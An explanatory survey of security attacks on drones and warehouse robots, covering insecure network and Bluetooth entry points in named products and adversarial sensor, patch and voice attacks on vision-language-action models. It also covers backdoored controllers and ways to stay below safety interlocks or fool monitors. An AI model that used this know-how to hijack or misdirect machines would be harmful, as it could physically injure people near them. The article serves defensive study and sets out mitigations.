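# Attacks on the AI control software of drones and warehouse robots, and how physical harm is limited

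## How does software control a drone or a warehouse robot?

Software controls how drones and warehouse robots move; people give them tasks but seldom steer them. The most common small drone is the quadrotor, an aircraft that climbs, tilts and turns by changing the speeds of its four propellers. Warehouse robots include driverless carts that carry goods across the floor and mechanical arms that lift items out of bins. For decades, engineers wrote the control software by hand as rules and equations. In some machines, they now replace parts of it with a learned controller, also called a policy, which is software trained from data or by trial and error to turn sensor readings into movement commands.

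Anyone who can interfere with this software can change how a heavy or fast machine moves near people. An attacker might feed the machine false sensor readings, plant hidden behaviour in a model during training, alter commands on their way to the motors, or send false orders over the network. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, traces how faults and attacks spread from one part of a machine to the next until they cause a collision or other physical harm. Engineers limit the harm with cross-checks between sensors, monitoring, independent safety systems and automatic stops. Which of these measures helps depends on where in the control cycle the attacker interferes.

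### The control cycle

PX4, an open-source autopilot, flies a quadrotor to a point on a map by splitting the job into steps that the drone repeats many times a second.

The cycle starts with the sensors. An inertial measurement unit, a chip that measures acceleration and rotation, typically takes 1,000 readings a second, and its driver software passes on a combined value 250 times a second. A satellite-navigation receiver measures position. Each sensor has its own errors, so a program called the estimator merges the readings into a best guess of the drone's state, which includes its position, speed and tilt. PX4's estimator is a Kalman filter. It predicts the new state from the old one and the measured motion, then corrects the prediction using the other sensors' readings, giving more weight to precise sensors than to noisy ones.

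Next comes the plan. A navigation program, which runs more slowly than the rest, takes the next waypoint from the mission. The controller compares this goal with the state and computes a correction. The drawings in PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show a standard cascade, in which an outer loop turns an error in position into a desired tilt and thrust, and inner loops turn the desired tilt into rotation. Many of these loops are PID controllers. For an error e, a PID controller outputs

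K_P · e + K_I · ∫e dt + K_D · de/dt

so that it responds to the present error, to the error that has built up over time, and to how fast the error is changing. The three K values are constants that an engineer tunes. A mixer then converts the result into a separate command for each motor. The propellers change speed, the drone moves, and the sensors measure the new motion.

Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *ASGARD*, a study of drones under attack, put the cycle into one line:

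a_t = π(s_t, g_t)

At each time step t, the controller π uses the state s_t and the goal g_t to compute an action a_t, the command that goes towards the motors. The controller can be a few PID formulas or a large neural network. In one drone, the state holds position and velocity, the goal is the next waypoint, and the action has four parts: pitch for forward movement, roll for sideways movement, thrust for height, and a gain that scales the overall speed. A mission counts as safe and successful if the drone reaches every waypoint and always stays within a set radius of its reference.

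The control loop corrects small disturbances. If wind pushes the drone east, the sensors detect the movement and the next command steers it back west. But if the estimated state is wrong, the same correction drives the machine off course. For example, a simple controller, a_t = K(g_t − s_t), commands a speed proportional to the estimated distance to the goal. If the estimated position is 3 metres too far east, the drone settles 3 metres west of its goal, where the software computes an error of zero.

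### Warehouse robots and the fleet controller

The formula also fits a warehouse cart, with wheel speeds as a_t and the next point on a route as g_t. An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows fixed or centrally planned routes, while an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) finds its own way around obstacles. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (Keith and La, 2024) explains that AMRs need no guides installed in the building. The AMRs it surveys carry from 36 kg to 1,500 kg, at speeds of up to about 2 metres a second.

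An AMR typically senses its surroundings with cameras and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Many AMRs work out s_t using simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which the software builds a map from features of the building and keeps a probability for each place where the robot might be. Route planning often relies on simple geometry. In an artificial potential field, for example, the software calculates a pull towards the target and a push away from each obstacle, and the robot moves in the direction of their sum. Many AMRs also carry a safety-rated laser scanner, which can stop them when something comes too close.

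A single warehouse may run hundreds of robots, and robots that plan only for themselves will cause jams. Central software called the fleet controller therefore gives them their tasks, routes and rights of way. Keith and La describe one such product, MiRFleet, which handles up to 100 robots and directs traffic in critical zones. The controller sends its orders over the network. Some fleets use VDA 5050, a message standard for vehicles from different makers. A cart run by a fleet controller thus receives g_t from outside the machine.

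Picking arms stand in one place and move goods between bins, shelves and boxes. The items vary in shape and often lie in a jumble, so it is hard to write rules for handling them. The same problem applies to humanoid robots, which have arms and can also move around.

### Where learning enters

A drone's controller can itself be learned. In reinforcement learning, the software tries out actions, usually in simulation, and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more likely. PX4's *RAPTOR* is a neural network of this kind with only 2,084 parameters. It takes in position, orientation and velocities and outputs motor commands, so one network replaces the whole cascade of controllers. Its developers flew it on more than ten real platforms, including quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. They had no crashes, but they advise new users to begin with a spring-loaded switch that returns control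 to an ordinary flight mode when released.

Other researchers keep a separate control layer beneath the learned one. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports flights of a real drone indoors and outdoors. The drone's learned controller issues 50 commands a second, and a low-level controller uses them to set the motor speeds 200 times a second.

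A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large model that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. VLAs are used mainly for arms and humanoids. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides a VLA into three parts. An encoder converts the image into tokens, the units that such models process. A vision-language model, trained beforehand on images and text from the internet, combines these tokens with the instruction. An action head turns the result into movement. In the notation above, the image and the robot's joint positions stand in for s_t, and the instruction is g_t. For the arm tested in *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a_t is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation, and one for how far the gripper closes.

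Large models are slow, so a modern VLA usually outputs a chunk of future actions (a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}) in a single pass. Sa and colleagues give 50 as a typical value of H for a two-armed robot. A robot that executes the whole chunk before processing a new image makes 50 movements based on one observation. At 50 commands a second, it would act on a misread image for a full second.

A language-model planner works at a higher level, turning a request such as "bring the returns to dock 4" into a list of steps that other software carries out. According to *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), this split has a practical advantage because a safety check can inspect the plan before anything moves. A VLA that goes straight from image to movement may never produce a plan that a person or a program could read.

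Mobile robots use learned models mostly for perception. A neural network labels objects in the camera image, such as pallets or people, and conventional software plans the route. So even if π consists entirely of hand-written formulas, s_t may contain the output of a learned model and be affected by that model's weaknesses.

### What is in commercial use

Most of this learned control was still in laboratories in 2026. Conventional cascades remain the standard way to fly a drone, and PX4's *Neural Network Control* labels both of the autopilot's neural-network modules experimental. Flying directly from camera images is further from commercial use. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), a drone in an indoor arena reached the viewpoint shown in a target photograph in 21 of 25 trials. The network ran on a workstation with a powerful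 graphics card, which sent commands to the drone by radio.

Picking arms are further along in the commercial use of VLAs. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Nomagic, a warehouse robotics company based in Warsaw, had deployed a VLA for paying customers. The company used it for unusual situations in which a robot gets stuck, and robots then needed human help roughly half as often. Nomagic (2026) had named one customer in May, the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, wrote that most robotics laboratories were still giving demonstrations.

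Humanoid robots are at the trial stage in warehouses. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the logistics company GXO will expand its trials of Apptronik's Apollo robot in working warehouses from 2027. If the trials succeed, the two companies plan to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years.

Amazon plans to let employees direct the next version of Proteus, its autonomous mobile robot (AMR), in plain language. The current version moves carts of up to nearly 400 kg at 25 sites in the United States and stays in the dock areas, as the Reuters reporter Davey wrote in June 2026. The next version will work across the warehouse floor and is due in Europe in the first half of 2027. Amazon does not always keep the systems it announces. It presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025 and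 had stopped using it in operations by the following February, according to an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*.

Many warehouse vehicles still run conventional navigation and planning software. Attacks on learned models cannot affect vehicles that have none, but false sensor signals and forged orders can still misdirect them.

### Where an attacker can intervene

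An attacker can interfere with the control cycle at four points, and each changes a different part of a_t = π(s_t, g_t).

| Point of attack | What changes | Example | What still looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | s_t or g_t is false | Sensor spoofing: feeding a sensor a false signal, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal | The controller computes the right command for the wrong situation |
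| The model | π is altered | A backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present | Performance in ordinary tests |
| The commands after they leave the model | a_t becomes a_t + b_t, where b_t is the attacker's change | An action-space attack: altering commands before the motors receive them | The controller's inputs and its own output |
| The messages between machines | g_t, or a report about another robot, is false | A forged order to a cart | Each robot carries out its orders correctly |

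The last column matters most to a safety engineer, because a check at one point can miss interference at another. Salehi and Pattabiraman stress this for action-space attacks, where the controller's inputs pass any check and the command it computes is sound, so the fault shows only in how the drone moves.

Liu and colleagues divide the cycle more finely, into twelve places where an attack can enter, and classify each attack by the first boundary it crosses. By this rule, a backdoor is an attack on the model even if a visible object later triggers it, because the attacker planted it before the robot went into use. Defenders can also use the rule to decide where to look first. A robot that drives to the wrong shelf may have a false position, a tampered route or an altered model, and each needs a different repair.

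Research has covered these places unevenly. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve the sensors and 29 involve the interface where a model's output becomes an executable command, and some involve both. They found far less on a robot's memory, its network software and the messages between robots. These figures reflect what researchers chose to study, and Liu and colleagues caution against reading them as the odds of a real attack.

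### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" for freedom from accidental harm and "security" for resistance to deliberate interference. Feng and colleagues point out that Chinese has a single word for both, and on a robot the two often overlap. A lidar may miss an obstacle because of an unlucky reflection or because someone aimed a laser at the sensor. Both are safety failures and can lead to the same collision, but the laser attack is also a security failure.

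Random faults and attacks nevertheless need different engineering, because the probabilities used to predict random faults don't apply to deliberate attacks. Suppose a drone carries two satellite-navigation receivers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. But a counterfeit signal reaches both receivers at once, so they agree on a false position and a program that compares them detects no error.

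Automatic limits can fail in a similar way. Salehi and Pattabiraman note that hardware interlocks on drones, where there are any, guard against catastrophic failures such as the complete loss of a motor. An attacker who makes small changes can push the drone gradually off its path without triggering the interlocks. The attacker can also stay just below an alarm threshold and wait until a person is standing nearby, conditions that a random fault would meet only by chance.

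Perfecting the model alone does not secure the robot either. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) describes robots with weaknesses in the parts around the model, including a local relay service that accepted forged commands and a cloud link that let outsiders hijack the owner's account. Such flaws can defeat the robot's safety rules even when the model works as designed. Runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor can take control from a complex, untrusted controller, has a similar weakness. If the monitor reads the same spoofed sensor as the controller, it will receive the same false data and wrongly classify the machine as safe.

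## How do attackers get into a robot's control software?

An attacker can mislead a camera or satellite-navigation receiver from outside the robot, but usually needs access to the robot's computer or network to alter its model, commands or messages. Most of the published ways to get that access exploit weaknesses also found in office computers and household gadgets, such as an open wireless connection or an unchanged default password, and have little to do with machine learning. On a robot, these weaknesses can give an attacker control of the motors.

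### Routes of entry

Many robots have a wireless interface for setting them up or steering them. For example, the owner's phone often sends a new robot the building's Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth. Before accepting such a message, the robot should authenticate the sender by checking that the sender has a secret outsiders lack. If the manufacturer leaves out this check, anyone within radio range may be able to send settings or even movement commands. Distance gives some protection against a flaw in Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, but none if the robot also has a mobile-phone connection or an address on the open internet.

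Attackers can also reach robots through a manufacturer's cloud service. The service has to check that a user has logged in and that the robot belongs to that user, but some services omit the ownership check. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how a researcher who goes by tokay0 bought two Shark robot vacuums and used the digital certificate from one to control the other. The certificate's permissions also covered other vacuums in the same cloud region, where tokay0 counted about 674,000 machines that gave the kind of reply linked to the command feature. Nobody is known to have attacked them. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the permissions on its servers in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install.

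Inside a robot, separate programs handle the cameras, the map and the motors, and software called middleware carries messages between them. The best-known middleware is the Robot Operating System (ROS). Its original version has no authentication, so any program that can reach the robot's internal network can read the messages and add its own. The successor, ROS 2, offers authentication, but the manufacturer has to switch it on. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), which searched the public internet for robots with exploitable settings, describes an early experiment that showed the problem. In 2012, McClean and colleagues set up a decoy ROS system at a hacker conference and found unencrypted messages and unprotected network ports.

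The same paper summarises the 2017 study of industrial robots by Quarta and colleagues, from Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro. They examined the controller of an industrial arm and successfully attacked a real one. Of the experts they surveyed in industry and universities, 30% had robots that were accessible from the internet. In the same year, Cerrudo and Apa, of the security company IOActive, tested more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank and Universal Robots. They found nearly 50 flaws, according to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). Weak or missing logins on several home and research robots let an attacker steer the machine, replace its firmware (built-in software) or read its sensors.

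Some manufacturers ship every unit with the same password and print it in the manual, so anyone who reads the manual can log in to any unit whose owner hasn't changed the password. A password stored inside a phone app is hardly safer, since anyone can download the app and search its files.

Attackers can reach the deepest parts of a robot's software through updates, because an update must be able to replace the robot's own programs. In February 2026 the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) recorded a flaw in the update process of robots made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of four-legged and humanoid robots. Unitree encrypted its updates, but outsiders could obtain the key material and alter an update that the robot would still accept. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree then sold, but nobody had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without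 the owner's knowledge.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to break into the operator's systems, because the operator unknowingly installs software the attacker has tampered with. Many learned controllers start from a model that another organisation trained, and a small company may rent a training service or buy recorded demonstrations. Any of these suppliers, or someone who has broken into their systems, could plant a backdoor in the model. The model file then arrives through the normal channel, so a firewall would not normally block it. Add-on programs from a robot's app marketplace pose the same risk.

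### What a count of flaws can show

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Its first analysis uses data up to 16 November. According to Modern Robotics, the group assessed 1,134 records and found that an attacker could exploit 897 of them (79%) over a network or from nearby, for instance by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably required some existing access to the computer.

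There are 255 robot-specific records, and attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by a user. The group could confirm a fix for 127 of the 255, just under half, compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 could have serious physical effects, but stresses that this figure comes from its own analysis, not from proven attacks.

These numbers cannot give an attack rate because a list of published flaws doesn't show how many attacks took place or how many robots were in use over the same period. A record may concern a laboratory prototype or a machine that has sold in the tens of thousands. The list also depends on which robots researchers can get. Two enthusiasts can afford to buy a four-legged robot together, but few people can buy a warehouse fleet to break into it. A manufacturer with many records may therefore have worse security, cheaper robots,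 or a better system for receiving reports.

The share of fixed flaws is uncertain too, because a manufacturer can repair a flaw without announcing it. The physical-effects figure depends on the judgement of people close to the security business. VicOne, a security company, helped to build the database, and a notice on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests, lists VicOne's researchers as organisers of the community's Robotic Hacking Village. These ties don't cast doubt on the counts, but a second opinion on the 81 would be useful.

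### Unitree's Go2 and G1

The security researcher Olivier Laflamme found flaws in two of Unitree's robots, both times working on privately owned machines. The earlier findings concern the four-legged Go2. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) explains that he and a colleague, Ruikai, bought a Go2 and found a serious flaw within two days of its arrival in October 2025. The robot's middleware did not authenticate senders. According to the official NVD record, an attacker on the same network could place a program on the robot that ran with root rights, the highest administrator rights on a computer, and stayed in place after a restart.

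A newer firmware version for ordinary buyers had already closed this route, but the two researchers then reached the same code by tampering with data in the robot's phone app. In November 2025, before a patch was available, somebody passed the confidential report outside Unitree, and a link to it appeared briefly on X. Unitree issued a patch in February 2026, about four months after the first discovery, and introduced a strict review of the programs that users upload to its marketplace. The EDU edition, meant for education and research, will probably keep the middleware flaw. Laflamme attributes this to the nature of that edition, whose buyers presumably want open access to program the robot themselves.

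Laflamme's second disclosure, in August 2026, concerns the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kg). The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two ways to gain root access to the computer that controls the robot's walking. One needed a connection to the robot's network. The other began within Bluetooth range, where the robot accepted the first setup messages from any device. A secret key protected the later steps, but Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key to any account holder who asked, without checking who owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could exploit a programming error to gain access to the rest of the computer.

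Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, so an attacker using the Bluetooth route now needs an account bound to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. It is less clear whether the robot itself has been fixed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable, and on 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed the flaws. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Modern Robotics reports that this version blocks the attack, but that Laflamme has not checked this.

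A compromised G1 could in principle attack the next one within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room, so the test doesn't show how far an attack would spread through a building, and the new ownership check stops the method he used. His was the second such warning in a year. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that in September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of four Unitree models, including the G1 and Go2, and warned that an attack using it could also spread from robot to robot. Two different flaws in the same setup function suggest that its design needed attention as well as the individual errors.

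### Ghost Robotics' Vision 60

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026) covers three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login. From there, the intruder could view the camera feeds, steer the robot, change sensor settings and send operational commands, including the emergency stop.

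One of the other two flaws could let a modified app join a session already in progress without the operator noticing. The second could let an attacker on the local network cut the operator off and prevent them from regaining control. A stop command is of little use for safety if the attacker can block the link that carries it. INCIBE reported no fix and recorded no exploitation.

The Wi-Fi password was therefore an important barrier, and the app had exposed such a password before. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), on an earlier version, reported Wi-Fi and remote-login credentials inside the app. The credentials were encrypted, but researchers recovered enough for INCIBE to warn that an attacker could take full control of the robot and cause physical damage. That version also accepted commands from any device that imitated the operator's tablet, over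 Wi-Fi or the mobile-phone network, and it let any device plugged into its cable sockets connect. INCIBE reported no fix then either.

### Warehouse vehicles from Mobile Industrial Robots

The clearest warehouse case, from 2020, involves Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), the Danish manufacturer that makes the MiRFleet fleet controller. Researchers confirmed three connected flaws in its MiR100 and MiR200 vehicles, two of them involving passwords. MiR told the researchers that three larger models might share at least the password flaws.

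Each vehicle ran its own Wi-Fi access point. The default name and password were widely known and appeared in old user guides, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10269*, an entry in a public catalogue of flaws. The control dashboard also had default passwords. With these, even a beginner could drive the vehicle remotely using MiR's own control screens, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270*. The vehicle's ROS middleware was also open on all its network connections, as GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* records. An attacker could get full access to it through the wired sockets, or over Wi-Fi with the weak password, and so take over the software on which the whole vehicle depends.

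Owners could remove much of the danger by changing the passwords. According to the catalogue, the middleware was open because it was badly set up. It recommends correct configuration, custom patches or both. Whether an intruder could have driven such a vehicle into a person depends on the vehicle's safety-rated scanner and on whether the intruder could access the scanner's controller.

### A drone's command link

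Drones have a similar weakness in the radio link to the operator. The PX4 autopilot exchanges messages with ground stations through a protocol called MAVLink, which does not require authentication by default. In March 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in its advisory *ICSA-26-090-02* that a stranger with access to the link could run any command on the autopilot's computer. It rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. The earlier Vision 60 used a command link based on the same protocol.

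CISA lists the affected version as a simulation build, in which the autopilot runs on an ordinary computer instead of a drone. But the weakness comes from a default setting of the protocol, so a real drone with the same setting would share it. PX4 can already solve this by signing its messages, and its developers recommend that users turn signing on for every link except USB. CISA knew of no public exploitation of the weakness.

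### From the robot's computer to its learned controller

An attacker can take over a robot's computer without changing its learned controller. An intruder with root access can stop the program that runs the model and send other commands to the motors. In the formula a_t = π(s_t, g_t), this replaces the commands a_t and leaves the controller π unchanged. People nearby may well notice, because the robot abandons its task. A dishonest model supplier, by contrast, can alter π without breaking into the robot.

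However, a takeover can let an intruder change the model. A learned controller is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which an intruder with root access can normally overwrite. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes Laflamme's list of what an intruder could do to a G1. The list includes swapping the onboard image-recognition models or adding a backdoor to them, tampering with perception and movement, and disabling collision detection. Laflamme presents these as possibilities that follow from root access, not as experimental results.

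Changing a robot's model has advantages for an attacker over controlling the robot directly. The changed model keeps working after the attacker disconnects and can behave normally until its trigger appears. The attacker can also copy the model's weights and use them to find inputs that the model misreads, which would help with later attacks through the camera even after the owner has closed the original route. If the robot sends recordings to the manufacturer for further training, false recordings might affect the next version of the model across the fleet.

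After a break-in, the owner needs to patch the flaw, change the passwords and confirm that the AI model is still the original. To check the model, the owner can easily compare its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) with the manufacturer's. A separate, trusted computer should calculate the hash, because an intruder with root access can make the robot report the expected hash for an altered model.

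### Closing the routes

How quickly a patch protects people depends on whether the flaw is in a cloud service or in the robot's firmware. When Unitree corrected its cloud service, the change covered every G1 at once. A firmware patch protects a robot only after someone installs it, which in a warehouse can mean taking vehicles out of service and retesting them. If there is no patch, as INCIBE reported for the Vision 60, the owner has to restrict access to the robot.

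A signed update carries proof of its origin. The manufacturer computes a signature from the update's contents, using a private key that never leaves its premises. The robot holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker cannot forge an update by taking a robot apart. Encryption alone gives weaker protection, as the flaw in Unitree's updates shows. The robot needs a key to decrypt the file, and an attacker who obtains that key may be able to produce a fake update.

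Manufacturers can sign model files in the same way. A signature proves who issued a model, but a company that unknowingly signs a backdoored model from a supplier will distribute it with a valid signature.

Authenticated messages apply a similar idea to each command. In a common design, the sender attaches a short code

c = F(k, m, t)

where k is a secret key, m is the message and t is a time stamp or counter. The robot computes the code again and rejects the message if the results differ. Someone without k cannot write a valid command, and cannot record an old one and send it later, because t would be out of date. This would have blocked the imitation of the operator's tablet in the earlier Vision 60. The protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret. In the G1's case the robot did ask for proof of a key, but the cloud service supplied that key to strangers. Nor does authentication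 help against a robot or fleet controller that an intruder already runs, since it holds valid keys.

Network separation limits who can attempt these attacks. CISA advises operators to keep control systems off the internet, put them behind firewalls and away from business networks, and use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection, for remote access. It adds that a VPN is only as secure as the devices connected to it. In a warehouse, separation would keep an infected office laptop from sending messages to the carts. It does not protect a robot's own Bluetooth or Wi-Fi access point, because someone nearby can connect without going through the firewall. The owner has to secure those connections on the robot itself or turn them off.

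### Duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Robot owners depend on manufacturers to disclose and repair flaws, and EU law is beginning to require both. The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and covers hardware and software with digital elements, including network-connected robots in general. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), dated that day. Most of its other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

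Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due no later than 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month.

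The duty to report active exploitation does not cover flaws that researchers have only demonstrated, so on present evidence it would not apply to most of the cases above. Over time, the reports could give authorities a record of actual attacks, which the Robotic Hacking Community's database lacks.

The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before December 2027. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, manufacturers need not search these older products for flaws, but a customer's complaint or a news report can start the time limit for reporting. The duty continues after a product's support period ends, when the manufacturer no longer has to handle vulnerabilities. If attackers exploit a flaw in a warehouse vehicle that is still in service after that period, the manufacturer must report it but does not have to repair it.

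## How can false readings, objects or words mislead a learned controller?

An attacker can mislead a learned controller by changing what the robot's cameras, microphones or navigation receiver pick up, without breaking into the robot. The model's weights stay the same, so strong passwords and signed updates do not stop the attack. In tests on real robots, false inputs have made robot arms drop objects and hit their surroundings, and have made a robot dog throw a punch instead of making a friendly gesture.

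### How a small change causes a large error

Researchers usually treat the attack as an optimisation problem. Let π(s) be the command that the controller computes from a reading s, for a fixed goal. The attacker looks for a change δ that will

maximise ‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖ while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars measure size, and ε is the largest change that the attacker can make or hide. For a camera image, ε might limit how much each pixel's brightness can change. For a sticker, it limits the area, and the attacker can print anything inside it. For an instruction, it might limit the number of altered letters, and the change applies to the goal g instead of s. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong command and searches for the δ that brings π(s + δ) closest to it.

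A small δ can have a large effect because a neural network adds up many inputs. A typical VLA takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose one output is a weighted sum of these numbers, whose weights all have size w but differ in sign. If every number shifts randomly by +ε or −ε, most of the shifts cancel, and the output typically moves by about √150,528 · εw, or 388εw. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose the shifts so that they all move the output in the same direction. The output then moves by 150,528εw, which is 388 times as far. For small changes to the input, many real networks behave roughly like a weighted sum.

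Some decisions are also all-or-nothing. If the model finds two cups almost equally likely to be the one in the instruction, a slight change in the input can make it choose the other cup, and the arm reaches for a different place.

A single wrong command rarely ruins a robot's task. The errors build up because each movement changes what the robot senses next. As Liu and colleagues explain, an image classifier's mistake has no effect on the next image, but a robot's mistake shifts its camera and its position, and the next command starts from there. A simple model of this is

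d_{t+1} = λd_t + b

where d_t is the robot's distance from its intended path, b is the error that the attack adds at each step, and λ describes how the controller responds to being off the path. Take b = 1 mm. A controller that corrects a fifth of the deviation at every step has λ = 0.8, and the robot settles 5 mm off course. With no correction (λ = 1), it is 100 mm off after 100 steps. If λ is only slightly above 1, at 1.02, the error reaches 312 mm. Learned controllers are at risk of this growth when they leave the region that their training demonstrations covered, because they have few examples of how to get back.

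### False sensor signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. The standard civilian GPS signal carries no proof of its origin, so a stronger counterfeit can make the receiver report a false position. The drone's control loop then responds to an error that doesn't exist and steers the drone the wrong way. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the controller. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested this on a small helicopter drone in the New Mexico desert. Their signal made the hovering drone descend, and a safety pilot had to take manual control.

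The drone's estimator gives some protection against false readings. It can reject a reported position that suddenly jumps while the inertial sensors measure no movement, but it may accept a false position that drifts slowly. Many detection methods use the residual, which is the gap between the reported position and the position expected from the inertial sensors. Developers can also train the controller to handle false readings, as with the drone controller ARMOR.

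Spoofing also happens outside experiments. At a Taiwanese security conference, the chief executive of VicOne cited GPS spoofing that affected more than 800 flights at several Indian airports, according to iThome's June 2026 report *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. Those airliners had crews, so the incidents don't show how an unsupervised drone would react. He also said that public catalogues of flaws contain almost no entries for attacks on sensors.

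Indoors, satellite signals matter little, and robots depend on cameras. A false report sent to a warehouse's fleet controller has a similar effect, but it arrives over the network. *Phantom Menace*, which Lu, Chen and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is the most thorough test of false signals against VLAs. They tried six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, using light, lasers, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model or the type of sensor but has to bring equipment near the robot.

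The researchers first tested four VLAs in LIBERO, a simulator of table-top tasks. In a laboratory, they then had a real Franka Panda arm pick up a block and put it down, ten times for each combination of model and attack. Without an attack, the arm succeeded in 33 of 40 runs. Under the six camera attacks, it succeeded in 12 of 240, and it never succeeded when a laser blinded the cameras.

Lu and colleagues saw four kinds of behaviour on the real arm:

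- The gripper opened unexpectedly and dropped its load.
- The arm or gripper hit an object or part of its surroundings.
- The arm picked up the wrong object.
- The arm moved erratically.

They did not report how often each occurred, which would matter for safety because a collision is more dangerous to a person beside the robot than a wrong choice of block.

The effects of the microphone attacks varied more. When noise blocked the spoken instruction, the real arm still succeeded in 10 of 40 runs. This may be because some scenes allow only one sensible task, which a model can guess without any instruction. In simulations where the same scene allowed several goals, success for the model π0 fell from 95.8% to 4.6%.

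A false spoken instruction to stay still made OpenVLA-OFT, which its developers built to follow language closely, fail completely. π0 and its variant π0-fast still succeeded in 9 of 10 runs each. Lu and colleagues suggest that these two models may have memorised which actions go with which scene. That makes them hard to hijack by voice, but they might also ignore a genuine order to stop.

The simulation results are also consistent with errors building up. When laser light put strong coloured stripes across the image, π0 still completed 94% of the short tasks that tested spatial relations. It completed only 40% of the long tasks with many steps, compared with 85% without the attack.

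### Objects in the camera's view

An attacker can also leave the sensor alone and put something misleading in front of it. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that a computer has optimised to change a model's output. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, made such patches for OpenVLA, a widely studied open-source VLA. They assumed white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. (An attacker with black-box access sees at most the model's outputs.)

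In the LIBERO simulator, the model failed 23.5% of the time with no patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and 100% with the best optimised patches. The noise patch was a control, and it shows that adding a distracting square to the picture does little harm by itself.

OpenVLA turns each part of a movement into one of 256 values, and a shift to the neighbouring value hardly changes what the arm does. Wang and colleagues therefore designed their patches to cause large errors. Some pushed the commands as far as possible from the correct ones, which made the arm swing widely off its path. Others changed the direction of movement, and the gripper sometimes drifted out of the camera's view. Targeted patches held one part of the movement at zero, which shortened the arm's reach along that axis. Suppressing wrist rotation was less effective when the task didn't need it, and some of those tasks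 still succeeded.

Wang and colleagues then tried the attack on a real UR10e industrial arm in 100 trials, with tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. The arm failed in 43% of cases with the patch. They counted only tasks that the model could do without the patch, but a real arm that succeeds once may still fail on a second attempt, so some of the 43% may be ordinary failures. They considered the arm's erratic movements dangerous to people nearby but did not measure speeds or forces.

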